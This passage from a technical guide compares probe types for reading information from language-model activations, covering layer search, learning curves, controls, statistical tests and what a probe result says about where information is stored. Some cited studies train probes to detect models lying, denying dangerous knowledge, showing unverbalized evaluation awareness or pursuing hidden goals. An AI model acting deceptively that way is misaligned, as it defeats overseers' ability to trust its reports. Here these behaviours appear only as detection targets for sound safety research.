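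Trying every combination of layer, token and probe type takes a lot of compute. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) shortened the search by first using logistic regression on the average token to pick the five layers with the best AUROC across different domains. It then compared three probe types and several token choices at only those layers, and logistic regression on the average token performed best. Choosing layers with a linear probe risks favouring those where the target is already linearly accessible. An MLP might do best at an earlier layer, before the model has finished the computation, so it should get its own layer search.

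When researchers try a hundred combinations of layer and token, the best one will look good partly by luck. They should therefore choose the layer and token on validation data and keep them fixed for the test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) chose the layer for each of its ten linear probes on held-out prompts from the original model, then used the same layer for every test on a specially trained version.

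### Add capacity in steps

The next step is to compare a linear probe with an MLP on the same activation, then with a probe that reads more tokens or layers, and finally with an adapter probe. Each step adds something different, so going straight from a linear probe to an adapter probe would leave the cause of any gain unclear.

The comparison is only fair if every probe is tuned with the same validation data, the same number of settings and the same number of random starts. If a larger probe could represent the same function as a smaller one but scores below it, the larger probe's training went wrong, as may have happened in Fabien Roger's quick test of adapters. Such a result doesn't show that the smaller probe has enough capacity.

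If the score stops rising as capacity grows, the smaller probe may be enough. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) looked for this point using probes that predict which steps of a model's reasoning matter. It tried linear probes and MLPs on activations averaged over all layers, versions that keep the layers separate, and small transformers that read every token at every layer. An MLP that kept the model's layers separate and had 128 hidden units was usually best, even though the search included MLPs with up to 4,096. The transformers did worse and took much more compute to train. Because they could read the most activations, their lower scores probably reflect the difficulty of training them rather than a lack of further information.

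A plateau can also have causes unrelated to the activations. For instance, labelling errors limit the score of even a perfect detector, so several probes may level off near the same value.

### Draw learning curves

Larger probes often need more labels, so comparing probes at a single training size can make the wrong one look better. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (Wu and Wei, 2026) measured this effect across 20 models and six targets, using training sets of 32 to a million labels. The examples came in pairs that differed only in the words that decide the label. For example, a pair might contain a true statement about someone's career and a copy that names the wrong employer.

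For one of their probes, the error, defined as 1 − AUROC, roughly followed

error = floor + (0.5 − floor) × *B*/(*B* + *D*√*N*)

where *D* is the number of labels, *N* is the model's size in billions of parameters, and *B* is a constant fitted to each family of models. With no labels the error is 0.5, which is guessing, and with many labels it approaches the floor. For true and false statements in the Qwen2.5 family, *B* is 3,400 and the floor is 0.15 × *N*⁻⁰·²². A model with 7 billion parameters then has a floor of about 0.10, and the formula predicts these scores:

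| Labels | Predicted AUROC |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.68 |
| 10,000 | 0.86 |
| 100,000 | 0.90 |

The formula's predictions typically differ from the measured errors by about 0.03, but the size of the effect is clear. A researcher who stopped at 1,000 labels could easily conclude that the model barely distinguishes truth from falsehood.

Wu and Wei compared this probe, which reads every token at every layer, with a linear probe on one token at one layer. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the larger probe has 100,352 weights and the smaller one 3,584. The smaller probe got close to its best score with fewer labels, but the larger one overtook it when labels were plentiful. The number of labels needed also depends on the model. The larger probe got halfway from guessing to its floor with about 240 labels on the 72-billion-parameter model, but needed about 8,200 on the smallest, which has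 half a billion parameters.

*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* found a similar pattern with probes that differ much less in size. Mean pooling did best on small training sets, while attention probes needed a minimum amount of data before they performed best.

Learning curves can also cross by chance. *Train After You Measure* (2026) fine-tuned a small language model to sort one person's emails by type. With 50 labels, the model did worse than always guessing the most common type. With 300, it beat a much simpler baseline by 4.5 percentage points, but with all the labels its lead was only 0.7 points. The test set had 135 emails, so the largest lead was about six emails. Training every method on the same labelled subsets reduces this noise. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) did this with five random draws at each training size, and subtracted one method's score from another's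 within each draw before averaging.

When one class is rare, the horizontal axis should count examples of that class. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025) trained probes to detect spam and dishonest answers from as few as one positive example. They compared balanced training sets with sets that had the same positives but many more negatives, 1,750 for spam and 340 for dishonesty. With 1 to 10 positives, the extra negatives raised the AUROC of the five best probes by an average of 0.045 for spam and 0.055 for dishonesty. With 50 to 150 positives, the gains were 0.000 and 0.007.

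A difference-of-means probe shows why this could happen. If each coordinate has variance *σ*² within a class, the estimated difference between the class means has variance *σ*²/5 + *σ*²/5 = 0.4*σ*² in that coordinate with five examples of each class. With five positives and 1,750 negatives, the variance drops to about 0.2*σ*². With 100 positives, the extra negatives also nearly halve the variance, but it is already too small to matter much.

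The paper's title overstates its results. When Tyagi and Heimersheim tested the spam probes on text messages instead of emails, the extra negatives raised the AUROC by 0.012 in the range of 1 to 10 positives but lowered the share of spam found at a 1% false positive rate by 0.031. They also asked a language model to write more spam based on the real examples. Doubling the positives this way helped about as much as doubling the real ones. Multiplying them by ten or twenty made the probes worse on average, so artificial examples can substitute for only a small increase in real ones.

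### Check that the larger probe can find more

If an MLP probe scores no higher than a linear probe, either the activation contains no more information about the target than the linear probe already reads, or the MLP failed to learn to read the rest. A positive control distinguishes these cases by training the MLP on a target that it should be able to read and a linear probe should not.

A convenient control is to train both probes on the XOR of two properties, which is positive when exactly one of them holds. The researcher picks properties that linear probes read well, such as whether a statement is about Europe and whether it contains "not", and collects equal numbers of all four combinations. If the linear probe scores near 0.5 and the MLP scores near 1, the MLP can find nonlinear information in these activations. If the linear probe also succeeds, the model already represents the combination,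 and the control needs another pair of properties. The control must use as many labels as the real experiment, because an MLP that reads XOR from 30,000 examples may fail with 1,000. A strong XOR signal is also easier to find than a faint one, so adding noise to the activations helps show how weak a signal the MLP can still detect.

Another option is to train a model so that its internal state is known. *Refit the Probe* (2026) did this with small networks on tasks such as tracking whether a count is odd or even. Probes read the known state almost perfectly in two of the three tasks and with 94% accuracy in the hardest case. An MLP scored up to 0.05 higher than a linear probe when training had directly supervised the content being probed, but showed no gain when training had supervised only the content's size. The first result makes the second more convincing because it shows that the MLP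 could improve on a linear probe.

A language model trained to hold a fact or pursue a hidden goal gives a more realistic control, but the training can leave traces that make the fact or goal too easy to detect. *How to train your model organism* (2026) proposes that such a model should reliably show the intended behaviour, keep its general abilities, and have no obvious, unrealistic signals in its text or activations. A probe that relies on those signals might not find the same fact in an ordinary model.

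### Test on different data

A probe's score on new data can fall because the probe learned the wrong feature, and a larger probe may learn the same wrong feature. Retraining the same small probe on the new data helps find the cause. If the retrained probe succeeds, the small probe had enough capacity and the problem was its original training data.

Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, ran this test on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They trained a linear probe on role-playing scenarios and applied it to three other kinds of deception, where its AUROC was 0.71, 0.87 and 0.61. Linear probes trained on the new data scored 0.94, 0.95 and 0.87, although they could use only 100 directions of the activations. Yoo and Skapars then trained a probe on the role-playing data again, but restricted it to 8 to 15 directions that they had picked using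 labels from the new data. This raised the AUROC by more than 0.2 on the two harder sets, so the original probe had more capacity than it needed.

Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, tested more directly whether expressive probes detect lies better. They trained several kinds of probe on examples that included fabrications, omissions and exaggerations, then tested them on four other datasets. In one dataset, for instance, the model denied having dangerous knowledge. These are the average AUROCs over the four datasets and two layers of a Mistral model:

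| Probe | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.47 |
| Quadratic probe, which can multiply coordinates | 0.42 |
| Logistic regression after reduction to two dimensions | 0.48 |
| Logistic regression on a follow-up question | 0.41 |
| "Upper bound" | 0.93 |

The upper-bound probe, which scores 0.93, is a logistic regression like the probe that scores 0.47, so the gap between them doesn't show a lack of capacity. To train the upper-bound probe, Moustafa and colleagues asked the model whether its last response was deceptive and used the activations from that follow-up on half of each test dataset. The probe in the fourth row also reads the follow-up but learned from the original training data, and it scores 0.41. Because these two probes have the same form and read the same tokens, the difference in their scores comes mainly from the training data.

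The upper bound is optimistic, because a probe trained on one half of a dataset and tested on the other can use that dataset's shortcuts. It still shows where a larger probe would be worth trying. In a Gemma model, the upper-bound probe reached only 0.61 on multiple-choice questions about dangerous topics. Training an MLP on the same half of the data would help show whether the probe's linear form limited that score.

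On the Mistral model, choosing a better layer could also improve scores more than using a more expressive probe. On the multiple-choice questions, logistic regression scored 0.64 at the earlier layer and 0.31 at the later one. At the same layer, no other type of probe that read the original answers beat logistic regression by more than 0.07 on any dataset. The Gemma model had one larger gap between probes. When the model denied having dangerous knowledge, the quadratic probe scored 0.54 and logistic regression 0.35, but 0.54 is still close to guessing. Moustafa and colleagues tried only two layers and did no significance tests, so the small differences may be noise.

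New data can also reverse the ranking of probes. In *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora*, Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan (2026) trained three kinds of linear probe and two kinds of MLP on seven models to predict language learners' level from 6,049 essays, which were in seven languages and came from nine collections. They scored the probes by weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement with the human ratings and 0 for chance agreement, and penalises large errors more than small ones. The probes averaged 0.587 when the test essays came from the same collections as the training essays, and 0.379 when they came from a collection left out of training. A baseline that used only the lengths of the texts, sentences and words fell less, from 0.446 to 0.336, so most of the probes' advantage disappeared.

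More capacity did not reliably prevent the drop in performance on new collections. On the model E5-Large, an MLP classifier scored higher than linear regression on the familiar collections (0.696 against 0.640) but lower on new ones (0.451 against 0.520). On the largest Qwen model, an MLP did better in both tests. Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan conclude that probing doesn't reliably find a general measure of proficiency. Part of the drop may come from the ratings, however, since each collection assigns levels differently and some contain almost no beginners or advanced learners.

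Even a test on familiar data can be more informative if its parts are scored separately. Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, examined a benchmark with three tasks, one of which produced far more hallucinations than the others. A rule that flagged every answer to that task had an AUROC of 0.71, compared with 0.73 for a leading detector. Linear probes scored 0.80 on the whole benchmark but 0.64 to 0.69 within individual tasks. On another dataset, both linear and nonlinear probes were close to chance.

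### How precise a match can be

Two probes that both score 0.90 may still differ, because a score depends on which examples are in the test set. Hanley and McNeil published a formula for this uncertainty in 1982. For an AUROC of *A* with *n*₁ positive and *n*₀ negative examples, the standard error (SE) is

SE = √{[*A*(1 − *A*) + (*n*₁ − 1)(*Q*₁ − *A*²) + (*n*₀ − 1)(*Q*₂ − *A*²)] / (*n*₁*n*₀)}

where *Q*₁ = *A*/(2 − *A*) and *Q*₂ = 2*A*²/(1 + *A*). *Q*₁ is the chance that two random positives both score above the same negative, and *Q*₂ is the chance that one positive scores above two random negatives. With *A* = 0.90, they are about 0.818 and 0.853.

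| Examples per class | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.023 | 0.86 to 0.94 |
| 500 | 0.010 | 0.88 to 0.92 |

The formula assumes a typical shape for the distribution of scores, but it seems to work well in practice. *Confidence limits, error bars and method comparison in molecular modeling. Part 1* compared it with a method that uses the actual scores and found close agreement on 40 real datasets. The two worst disagreements came from datasets with 8 and 16 positives. A more serious problem is that the formula assumes examples are independent. *Artificial Intelligence for Breast MRI Lesion Classification* warns that the formula can understate the uncertainty when several examples come from one patient. It can do the same when several tokens come from one answer, or when many statements are built from one template.

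Testing both probes on the same examples makes the comparison more precise, because a hard example tends to lower both scores. If the two AUROCs have correlation *r*, the standard error of their difference is

√(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2*r* × SE₁ × SE₂)

With 500 examples per class and AUROCs near 0.90, the standard error of the difference between two probes' AUROCs is 0.014 for separate test sets (*r* = 0) and 0.006 when the two estimates have a correlation of *r* = 0.8. A higher correlation can also greatly reduce the number of test examples needed. In *Sample size and power analysis for ROC AUC differences in diagnostic tests*, Emir, Can and colleagues (2026) calculated that an 80% chance of detecting a difference between AUROCs of 0.80 and 0.82 requires 2,807 examples per class when the correlation between the two tests is 0.3, and 909 when it is 0.8.

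A small test set will miss most differences between probes, so failing to find one doesn't establish a match. To claim a match, a researcher has to decide before the test what difference would be too small to matter, such as 0.02. The probes match within this margin if the 90% confidence interval for their difference lies between −0.02 and +0.02. (This is equivalent to two one-sided tests at the 5% level.) With 500 examples per class and *r* = 0.8, the interval extends about 0.010 on each side, so an observed difference of 0.005 would count as a match. With 100 per class, it extends 0.024, so even identical scores wouldn't establish a match. The margin should be smaller when scores are close to 1, since a drop from 0.99 to 0.97 triples the error.

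*On the data requirements of probing* tried to predict the necessary amount of data from a small pilot. It used a theoretical bound to calculate how many training examples would bring the error below half the difference between two probes in the pilot. The estimates were too unstable to use. For a comparison of BERT with older word vectors, they ranged from 158,000 to 4.6 million examples depending on the pilot, although about 16,000 were enough. The bound also miscounts the possible probes, as 2³² times the number of weights instead of 2³² raised to that number. Correcting this would raise one recommendation from about 22,000 examples to roughly 8 million.

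The paper's experiments are more useful than its bound. Logistic regression and a small MLP performed so similarly at detecting swapped words from BERT's activations that 16,384 test examples were too few to distinguish them reliably. It is plausible that the two probes perform equally well, but a claim of equivalence would still need to specify the largest difference that counts as negligible.

None of these standard errors includes variation from training. A different training sample or random start can also change a probe's score, so the comparison should be repeated with several of each.

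### A worked decision

In this invented example, a researcher wants to detect false dates in long emails. The test set has 500 emails with a false date and 500 without. The margin is 0.02. The researcher tries the same number of settings for each probe and searches for each probe's best layer separately. The last column shows results on 1,000 emails from a different company, half of them with false dates.

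| Probe (invented AUROCs) | 500 labels | 4,000 labels | 32,000 labels | Training score at 32,000 | Other company |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, last token | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| MLP, last token | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.70 |
| Attention, all tokens | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| Adapters, last token | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.80 |

With only 500 labels, the linear probe would beat the MLP, and the researcher might stop there. But the MLP scores 0.56 on an XOR control with 500 labels, so its loss to the linear probe with so few labels means very little.

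With 32,000 labels, the MLP scores 0.96 on the control and exactly matches the linear probe on the real target. Assuming a correlation of 0.8, the 90% interval for their difference is about −0.015 to +0.015, within the margin. A hidden layer of this kind evidently doesn't help at the last token. The linear probe also has a low training score and has barely improved since 4,000 labels, so collecting more emails for it would be a waste.

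The attention probe gains 0.11, which suggests the last token was the main limitation. The adapters gain another 0.02 (interval about 0.01 to 0.03), so they don't match the attention probe within the margin. Both curves are still rising, and the researcher can't yet say the attention probe has enough capacity.

But on the other company's emails, the attention probe scores 0.05 higher than the adapters (interval about 0.04 to 0.06). The attention probe is therefore the better choice for now for a detector that has to work at several companies. The next labels should come from other companies, and both probes should train on them. If the adapters then catch up, the training data caused the gap. If they fall further behind, their extra capacity is probably fitting features of individual companies.

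## What a match or a gap says about where the information is stored

In the invented email example, adapters on the last token scored 0.92 and a linear probe scored 0.79. "Stored" can mean at least four things, and neither score tests all of them. So the gap isn't enough to conclude that the model stores the missing information somewhere else, and a match wouldn't have been enough to conclude that it stores everything at the last token.

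### Four meanings of "stored"

Suppose a model reads "The Berlin Wall fell in 1979." The model may have learned the correct date in training, in which case its weights store the date whatever text it is reading. As it reads this sentence, it may also compute something from that date, such as the size of the error, and represent the result in its activations. A linear probe may be able to read that result at a particular layer and token. The model may also use the result, in which case removing it from the activations would change the output.

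A model can meet one of these conditions without meeting the next. If the prompt supplies a date, the model's activations can also contain that date even if its weights never stored it. A linear probe tests only whether the target is linearly accessible. An adapter probe tests what a modified model can extract from the text with help from its weights. Neither probe tests whether the original model uses the target.

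*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) separates facts that a model holds from facts that it can recall when asked. A fact counts as held if the model can usually supply it after reading the Wikipedia passage that leads up to it, and as known if the model can also answer four differently worded questions about it, two of them reversed. Without step-by-step reasoning, the strongest models held 95–98% of the 2,150 facts but could not recall 25–33%. Reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that models held but didn't know directly. The definitions exaggerate the difference somewhat, because "held" required only one success out of two while "known" required four out of four. Still, a probe's failure to find a fact while the model reads one question is weak evidence that the weights lack it.

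An older experiment shows the same separation inside the network. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models: Part 3.1*, trained small models on biographies of 100,000 invented people, with employers, universities and other details chosen at random. When each person had one biography, with the details always in the same order, the models learned to reproduce the text almost perfectly. But a nearly linear probe predicted the employer correctly only about 2% of the time before the token just preceding the employer's name, and almost always at that token. The models seem to have learned to work out the employer from the preceding details rather than the person's name. When each person had five biographies, in different words and orders, the probe succeeded before any of the details had appeared. Both sets of models stored the employers in their weights, but only the models trained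 on five biographies per person had them linearly accessible near the person's name.

### What a match shows

If a linear probe and a well-trained adapter probe get the same high score at the same layer, the target is linearly accessible there, and the adapters' extra computation didn't improve the score on those data. A linear probe is then enough for a low-compute detector on similar data. But the two scores can also match for other reasons.

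Labelling errors may limit both scores. A researcher can check by relabelling part of the test set more carefully and scoring both probes again. If the adapters score higher than the other probe on the corrected labels, the errors were hiding a gap.

The adapters may be badly trained, which a positive control can reveal. A suitable target for this control is whether exactly one of two chosen words appears in a text's opening paragraph, with the answer read at the last token.

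Both probes may have learned the same shortcut, in which case both should do worse on examples that lack it. The test set may also be too small to detect a difference between them, which the confidence interval for the difference will show.

A match between two low scores is even weaker evidence of what the weights store. Allen-Zhu and Li added low-rank adapters to the query and value matrices of the models that had seen only one biography per person, but the probes did not become significantly more accurate. From this result alone, a researcher might conclude that the models had never learned where people worked, although they could reproduce every employer in its usual place in the biography.

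### Why a match doesn't single out one layer

A match at layer 12 does not make layer 12 the place where the model keeps the information. Each layer adds an update to the residual stream, so for a probe with weights *w*,

*w*·*h*₁₃ = *w*·*h*₁₂ + *w*·(update from layer 13)

If the update is nearly perpendicular to *w*, the score hardly changes, so the same probe works at layer 13 and may keep working for many layers. Attention can also copy the information to other tokens.

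*Refit the Probe* gives an example of the trouble this causes. In small networks trained to track how deeply brackets are nested, linear probes reached an accuracy of exactly 1.000 at two to four consecutive layers, so the "best" layer among them was determined by chance. For one type of network, it was the third layer in some training runs and the fourth in others. Deleting the probe's direction removed 12–14% of the network's accuracy above chance at one of these layers and none at the other. Averaging the runs would have made this difference between layers look like variation between the networks.

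The earliest layer at which the scores match is more informative, because it gives an upper limit on how much of the model's computation is needed to make the target linearly accessible. It still doesn't identify which weights performed that computation. An MLP at layer 5 might retrieve a date that becomes linearly accessible only at layer 9, after another component has compared it with the date in the text.

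### What a gap leaves open

When the adapters do better, the information that the linear probe lacks could be in several places.

| Where the missing information may be | What should close the gap |
|---|---|
| At another token | A linear or attention probe that reads every token |
| At another layer | A linear probe at that layer |
| In the same activation, in a nonlinear form | An MLP probe on that activation |
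| In the weights, but not retrieved for this text | Adapters, or a prompt that triggers the retrieval |
| In the training labels | Adapters, but only for facts that the labels cover |

The last two rows are easy to confuse because in both cases no probe on the frozen activations will close the gap. If the training set includes a labelled statement about the Berlin Wall, the adapters may learn the date from the label.

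Testing a model on biographies of people left out of fine-tuning helps show whether fine-tuning taught it the answers or taught it to retrieve facts it had already stored. Allen-Zhu and Li fine-tuned their models on questions about half of the people and tested them on the other half. Because the details were random, the answers for one half reveal almost nothing about the other. A fully fine-tuned model could answer nearly every question about people in the fine-tuning half, even if it had seen only one biography for each. On the other people, it got 9.7% right after one biography each and 96.6% after five varied ones, a difference that testing on the fine-tuning half would have hidden.

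Splitting the facts this way does not detect a skill that the labels taught, such as addition, but learning curves can help. An adapter that does well after a few dozen labels is more likely to have triggered an ability the model already had than to have learned it from scratch.

A gap can also appear between a probe and the model's own answers. Venugopal, Mahjoubi and Olivetti (2026), in *Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs*, used LoRA to train models to write out the properties of materials, then probed the trained models at the last token of the prompt. The probes matched or beat the written answers for the band gap, which affects how well a material conducts electricity. For the dielectric constant, which describes a material's response to an electric field, the probes' error was about 6 to 7, compared with 2.3 for the written answers. The probes did worse at every layer, whether they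 were linear or MLP. The LoRA adapters were active for both the probes and the written answers, so they can't explain the difference.

Venugopal and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning taught the models something that isn't accessible in the activations. But models compute their written answers from activations, so the information must be in some of them. The probes read only the token before the number begins. Models usually write a number as several tokens, and they may not have worked out the later digits by then. Probing the tokens of the answer could test this. Unusual materials also cause much of the gap. For materials within half a standard deviation of the average, the probes' error was only 0.9 to 1.6 times that of the written answers. The dielectric dataset was much smaller than the band-gap dataset, but reducing the band-gap data to match it did not produce a similar gap. This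 is evidence against scarce data as the explanation.

### Moving the adapters

A researcher can narrow down the cause of a gap by changing which layers have adapters. Suppose a model has 32 layers and a linear probe at layer 16. In one test, the researcher adds adapters to layers 1 to 16 and still reads the score at layer 16. In the other, the researcher freezes those layers, adds adapters to layers 17 to 32, and reads the score at layer 32.

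The lower adapters can add new information to the activations at layer 16, but the upper adapters don't change any token's activation there, so they can only use information about the text that those activations already contain. If the upper adapters do as well as the lower ones, layer 16 already held what they needed, at one token or another. If only the lower adapters help, and the upper ones pass a control that shows they trained properly, the model probably has to do something differently before layer 16. The comparison also needs a linear probe at layer 32 of the frozen model, because the upper layers do useful computation even without adapters.

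An important limit of this test is that the upper layers have their own weights, which may include the date the Wall fell, so they can add facts that were not in the activations at layer 16. Layer 16 unsurprisingly holds enough for them to start from, since its activations almost certainly identify the whole text. The test is stricter when fewer layers remain above the frozen ones, because fewer layers can do less new computation.

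If only one layer is adapted, the test can also distinguish between two rows of the table. Adapters on the attention matrices can bring in information from other tokens. Adapters on the MLP alone leave attention unchanged, so they can only change how the model processes information that has already reached the token.

Researchers have run parts of this test:

- Obeso and colleagues put adapters in every layer before the readout and beat a linear probe at the same layer.
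- The Anthropic study of harmful prompts retrained only a model's last layers, with all their weights, and found that one layer was nearly enough.
- Allen-Zhu and Li put a low-rank update on the word embeddings, before the first layer, and trained a linear readout at the last. For GPT-2 Small, a rank-2 update has about 102,000 parameters.
- *Physics of Language Models: Part 2.1* (2024) used the same design with rank 8 to probe what a model works out while it solves school mathematics problems.

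The updates to the embeddings were meant to adapt the model to the probing task, not to test where information is stored. They change the input to every layer, so in principle they could create new content throughout the model. Their low rank makes this harder but doesn't rule it out.

None of these studies trained the same adapters on the same target both below and above a chosen layer. This comparison would be most useful for the detection of invented names and dates. In Obeso's 8-billion-parameter model, a researcher could freeze everything up to the current readout at layer 30, put adapters in the last two layers, and move the readout to the end of the model. If the AUROC stayed near 0.89, the frozen activations at layer 30 already held nearly everything the adapters used. If it fell to the linear probe's 0.85, the gain probably depended on changing the earlier layers.

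### Whether the model uses what a probe can read

Even a perfect match doesn't show whether the model uses the information. In the image-reading models that Fedzechkina and colleagues studied, details that the question didn't ask about were linearly accessible. Some of these details could even be recovered from the models' scores for output tokens other than "Yes" and "No".

To test for use, researchers often delete the direction that a linear probe found and see whether the model's performance falls:

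*h*′ = *h* − (*h*·*ŵ*)*ŵ*

Here *ŵ* is the probe's weight vector, scaled to length 1. *Refit the Probe* shows that deleting this direction usually fails to remove the target. In 58 of 60 trained networks, a new probe trained on the altered activations had accuracy within 0.02 of the original probe's.

The paper explains this with an activation that holds the target twice, as (*y*, *y*), and a probe that reads the first coordinate. Deleting that coordinate leaves (0, *y*), from which a new probe can still read the target perfectly. The model's performance collapses if it reads the first coordinate and doesn't change if it reads the second, so neither result shows whether the model needs *y*.

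*Refit the Probe* therefore deletes directions one after another, training a new probe each time, until linear probes do no better than guessing or it reaches a set limit. It then removes all these directions while the network runs and compares the damage with that from removing the same number of random directions. On two tasks, tracking whether a count is odd or even and combining a series of permutations, the information had looked unused because deleting a single direction lowered the networks' performance above chance by at most 4.9%. Removing the whole set lowered it by 78–98% in nine of ten combinations of task and network, while removing random directions lowered it by at most 4%, which showed that the networks needed the information.

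The tenth combination averaged 46%, with large differences between training runs. In one run, removing 23 directions left a new probe at chance, but the network still solved the task. A nonlinear copy of the target might explain this, and the method cannot rule one out. For two pretrained models with 130 and 160 million parameters, the removal reduced performance on the odd-or-even task by 89% and 71%. The removal was usually incomplete, so some of the target was still linearly accessible.

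The iterative method often removed close to 100 of a layer's 128 directions, which can also destroy other information. Removing random directions instead controls for general damage, but not for the loss of features that tend to occur with the target. For a target with two classes, the equal-means theorem implies that removing one direction is enough, provided it is the difference between the class means and not the probe's own weights. In the two-coordinate example, this direction is (1, 1), and deleting it removes both copies.

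The iterative test comes from Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*. They removed grammatical properties from BERT's final activations and measured how often it still predicted the right word:

| Property removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Directions removed | Word accuracy: before / after | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 92.3% | 264 | 94.1% / 61.9% | 89.7% |
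| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.0% / 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 94.1% / 7.1% | 12.3% |

A probe could tell fairly well whether a word began a phrase, but removing this information did no harm. When BERT had to guess hidden words, removing it did lower accuracy, but by less than one percentage point. The last row is much less informative, because the procedure removed 738 of the activation's 768 directions, and removing that many at random was nearly as damaging.

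Elazar and colleagues found almost no correlation between a probe's accuracy on a property and the property's importance to BERT. They tested only six properties, too few to show that accuracy and importance are unrelated in general, but the phrase example is enough to show that high accuracy doesn't guarantee that the model uses the property.

They also removed part-of-speech information from earlier layers and probed the layers that followed. When they removed it from any of the first seven layers, the accuracy of later probes was only about 6 to 13 points below normal. Removing a target at one layer therefore doesn't remove it from the model, since later layers evidently rebuilt much of what was missing, presumably from information that linear probes couldn't read.

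### When the activations hold more than the answer shows

*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) compared what a linear probe can read from a model's activations with the answers the model gives. The researchers asked three models about 1,700 factual questions, such as which company made a certain vehicle. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question and added the correct answer if the model had not produced it. A linear probe then scored whether each answer was correct, using the activation after the question and answer. For each question, they measured the fraction of pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer that the probe put in the right order, which is much like an AUROC within a single question.

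The probe outperformed every score based on the models' output probabilities for all three models and all four types of question. Its average advantage over the best of those scores was 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. It could not have learned the answers from its labels, because its training set excluded the facts in the test. For 7.2% of the questions, it ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model had not given a correct answer in 1,000 attempts. The probe can't have done this merely by detecting answers that the model was likely to give. Its correct training examples were the answers the models were most likely to give, so such a probe would have given a low rank to an answer that the model never gave.

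But the probe read the activations after the candidate answer was already in the text, so its result shows only that the model can recognise a correct answer. That answer may not have been in the activations while the model was generating its own. The best output score also came from showing the model an answer and asking whether it was true. Calderon and colleagues suggest that such hidden knowledge may consist of facts that the right prompt could bring out. If so, much of it would be stored in the weights and would reach the activations only once the text supplied a good enough cue.

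Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026), in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, avoid this problem because their probes read only the question. They asked seven open models which of two numbers, such as 5.7 × 10² and 580, was larger when one was in scientific notation. The models answered correctly 50–70% of the time, against 50% for guessing. A linear probe on the last token of the question was right 93.5–98.9% of the time. The result of the comparison was therefore linearly accessible just before each model answered, and most of the models made little use of it.

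The probes had an advantage, since they were trained on labelled comparisons while the models saw only one example in the prompt. Two of the models nearly always chose the second number, whatever its size. Fine-tuning raised the models' average accuracy from 57% to 92%, which suggests that they mostly had to learn to connect their answer to information they already had. Adding the probe's loss to the fine-tuning raised the average to 95%, although one model's accuracy fell slightly. These results don't prove that the models answer by using what the probe reads, because, as Yuchi and colleagues note, they never changed these activations while a model was answering to see whether its answer would change.

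### Why finding a fact doesn't show where to edit it

If a model stored each fact in one place, researchers could find that place and change the fact there. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this with 652 facts known to GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. They added noise to the subject of each fact, such as "Paris", so that the model no longer gave the right answer. They then restored the original MLP outputs for a few layers at a time and located the fact in the layers that brought the answer back.

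They also edited each fact at various layers with ROME, a method that makes a rank-1 change to one MLP matrix. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in how well the edits worked, and adding information about where each fact was stored raised this to only 94.8%. This is partly because the edits were over 96% successful at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation left to explain. But the information added almost as little with other editing methods, and when the aim was to erase or strengthen a fact instead of replacing it.

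Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a fact and that some of them happen to do so. An edit at one layer can override what other layers have added to the residual stream. A ROME edit has the same form as a rank-1 adapter, so the same caution applies to adapter probes. If adapters at layer 6 make a fact linearly accessible, a small change to the weights at layer 6 is enough to do this, but the fact itself may be stored in other layers' weights.
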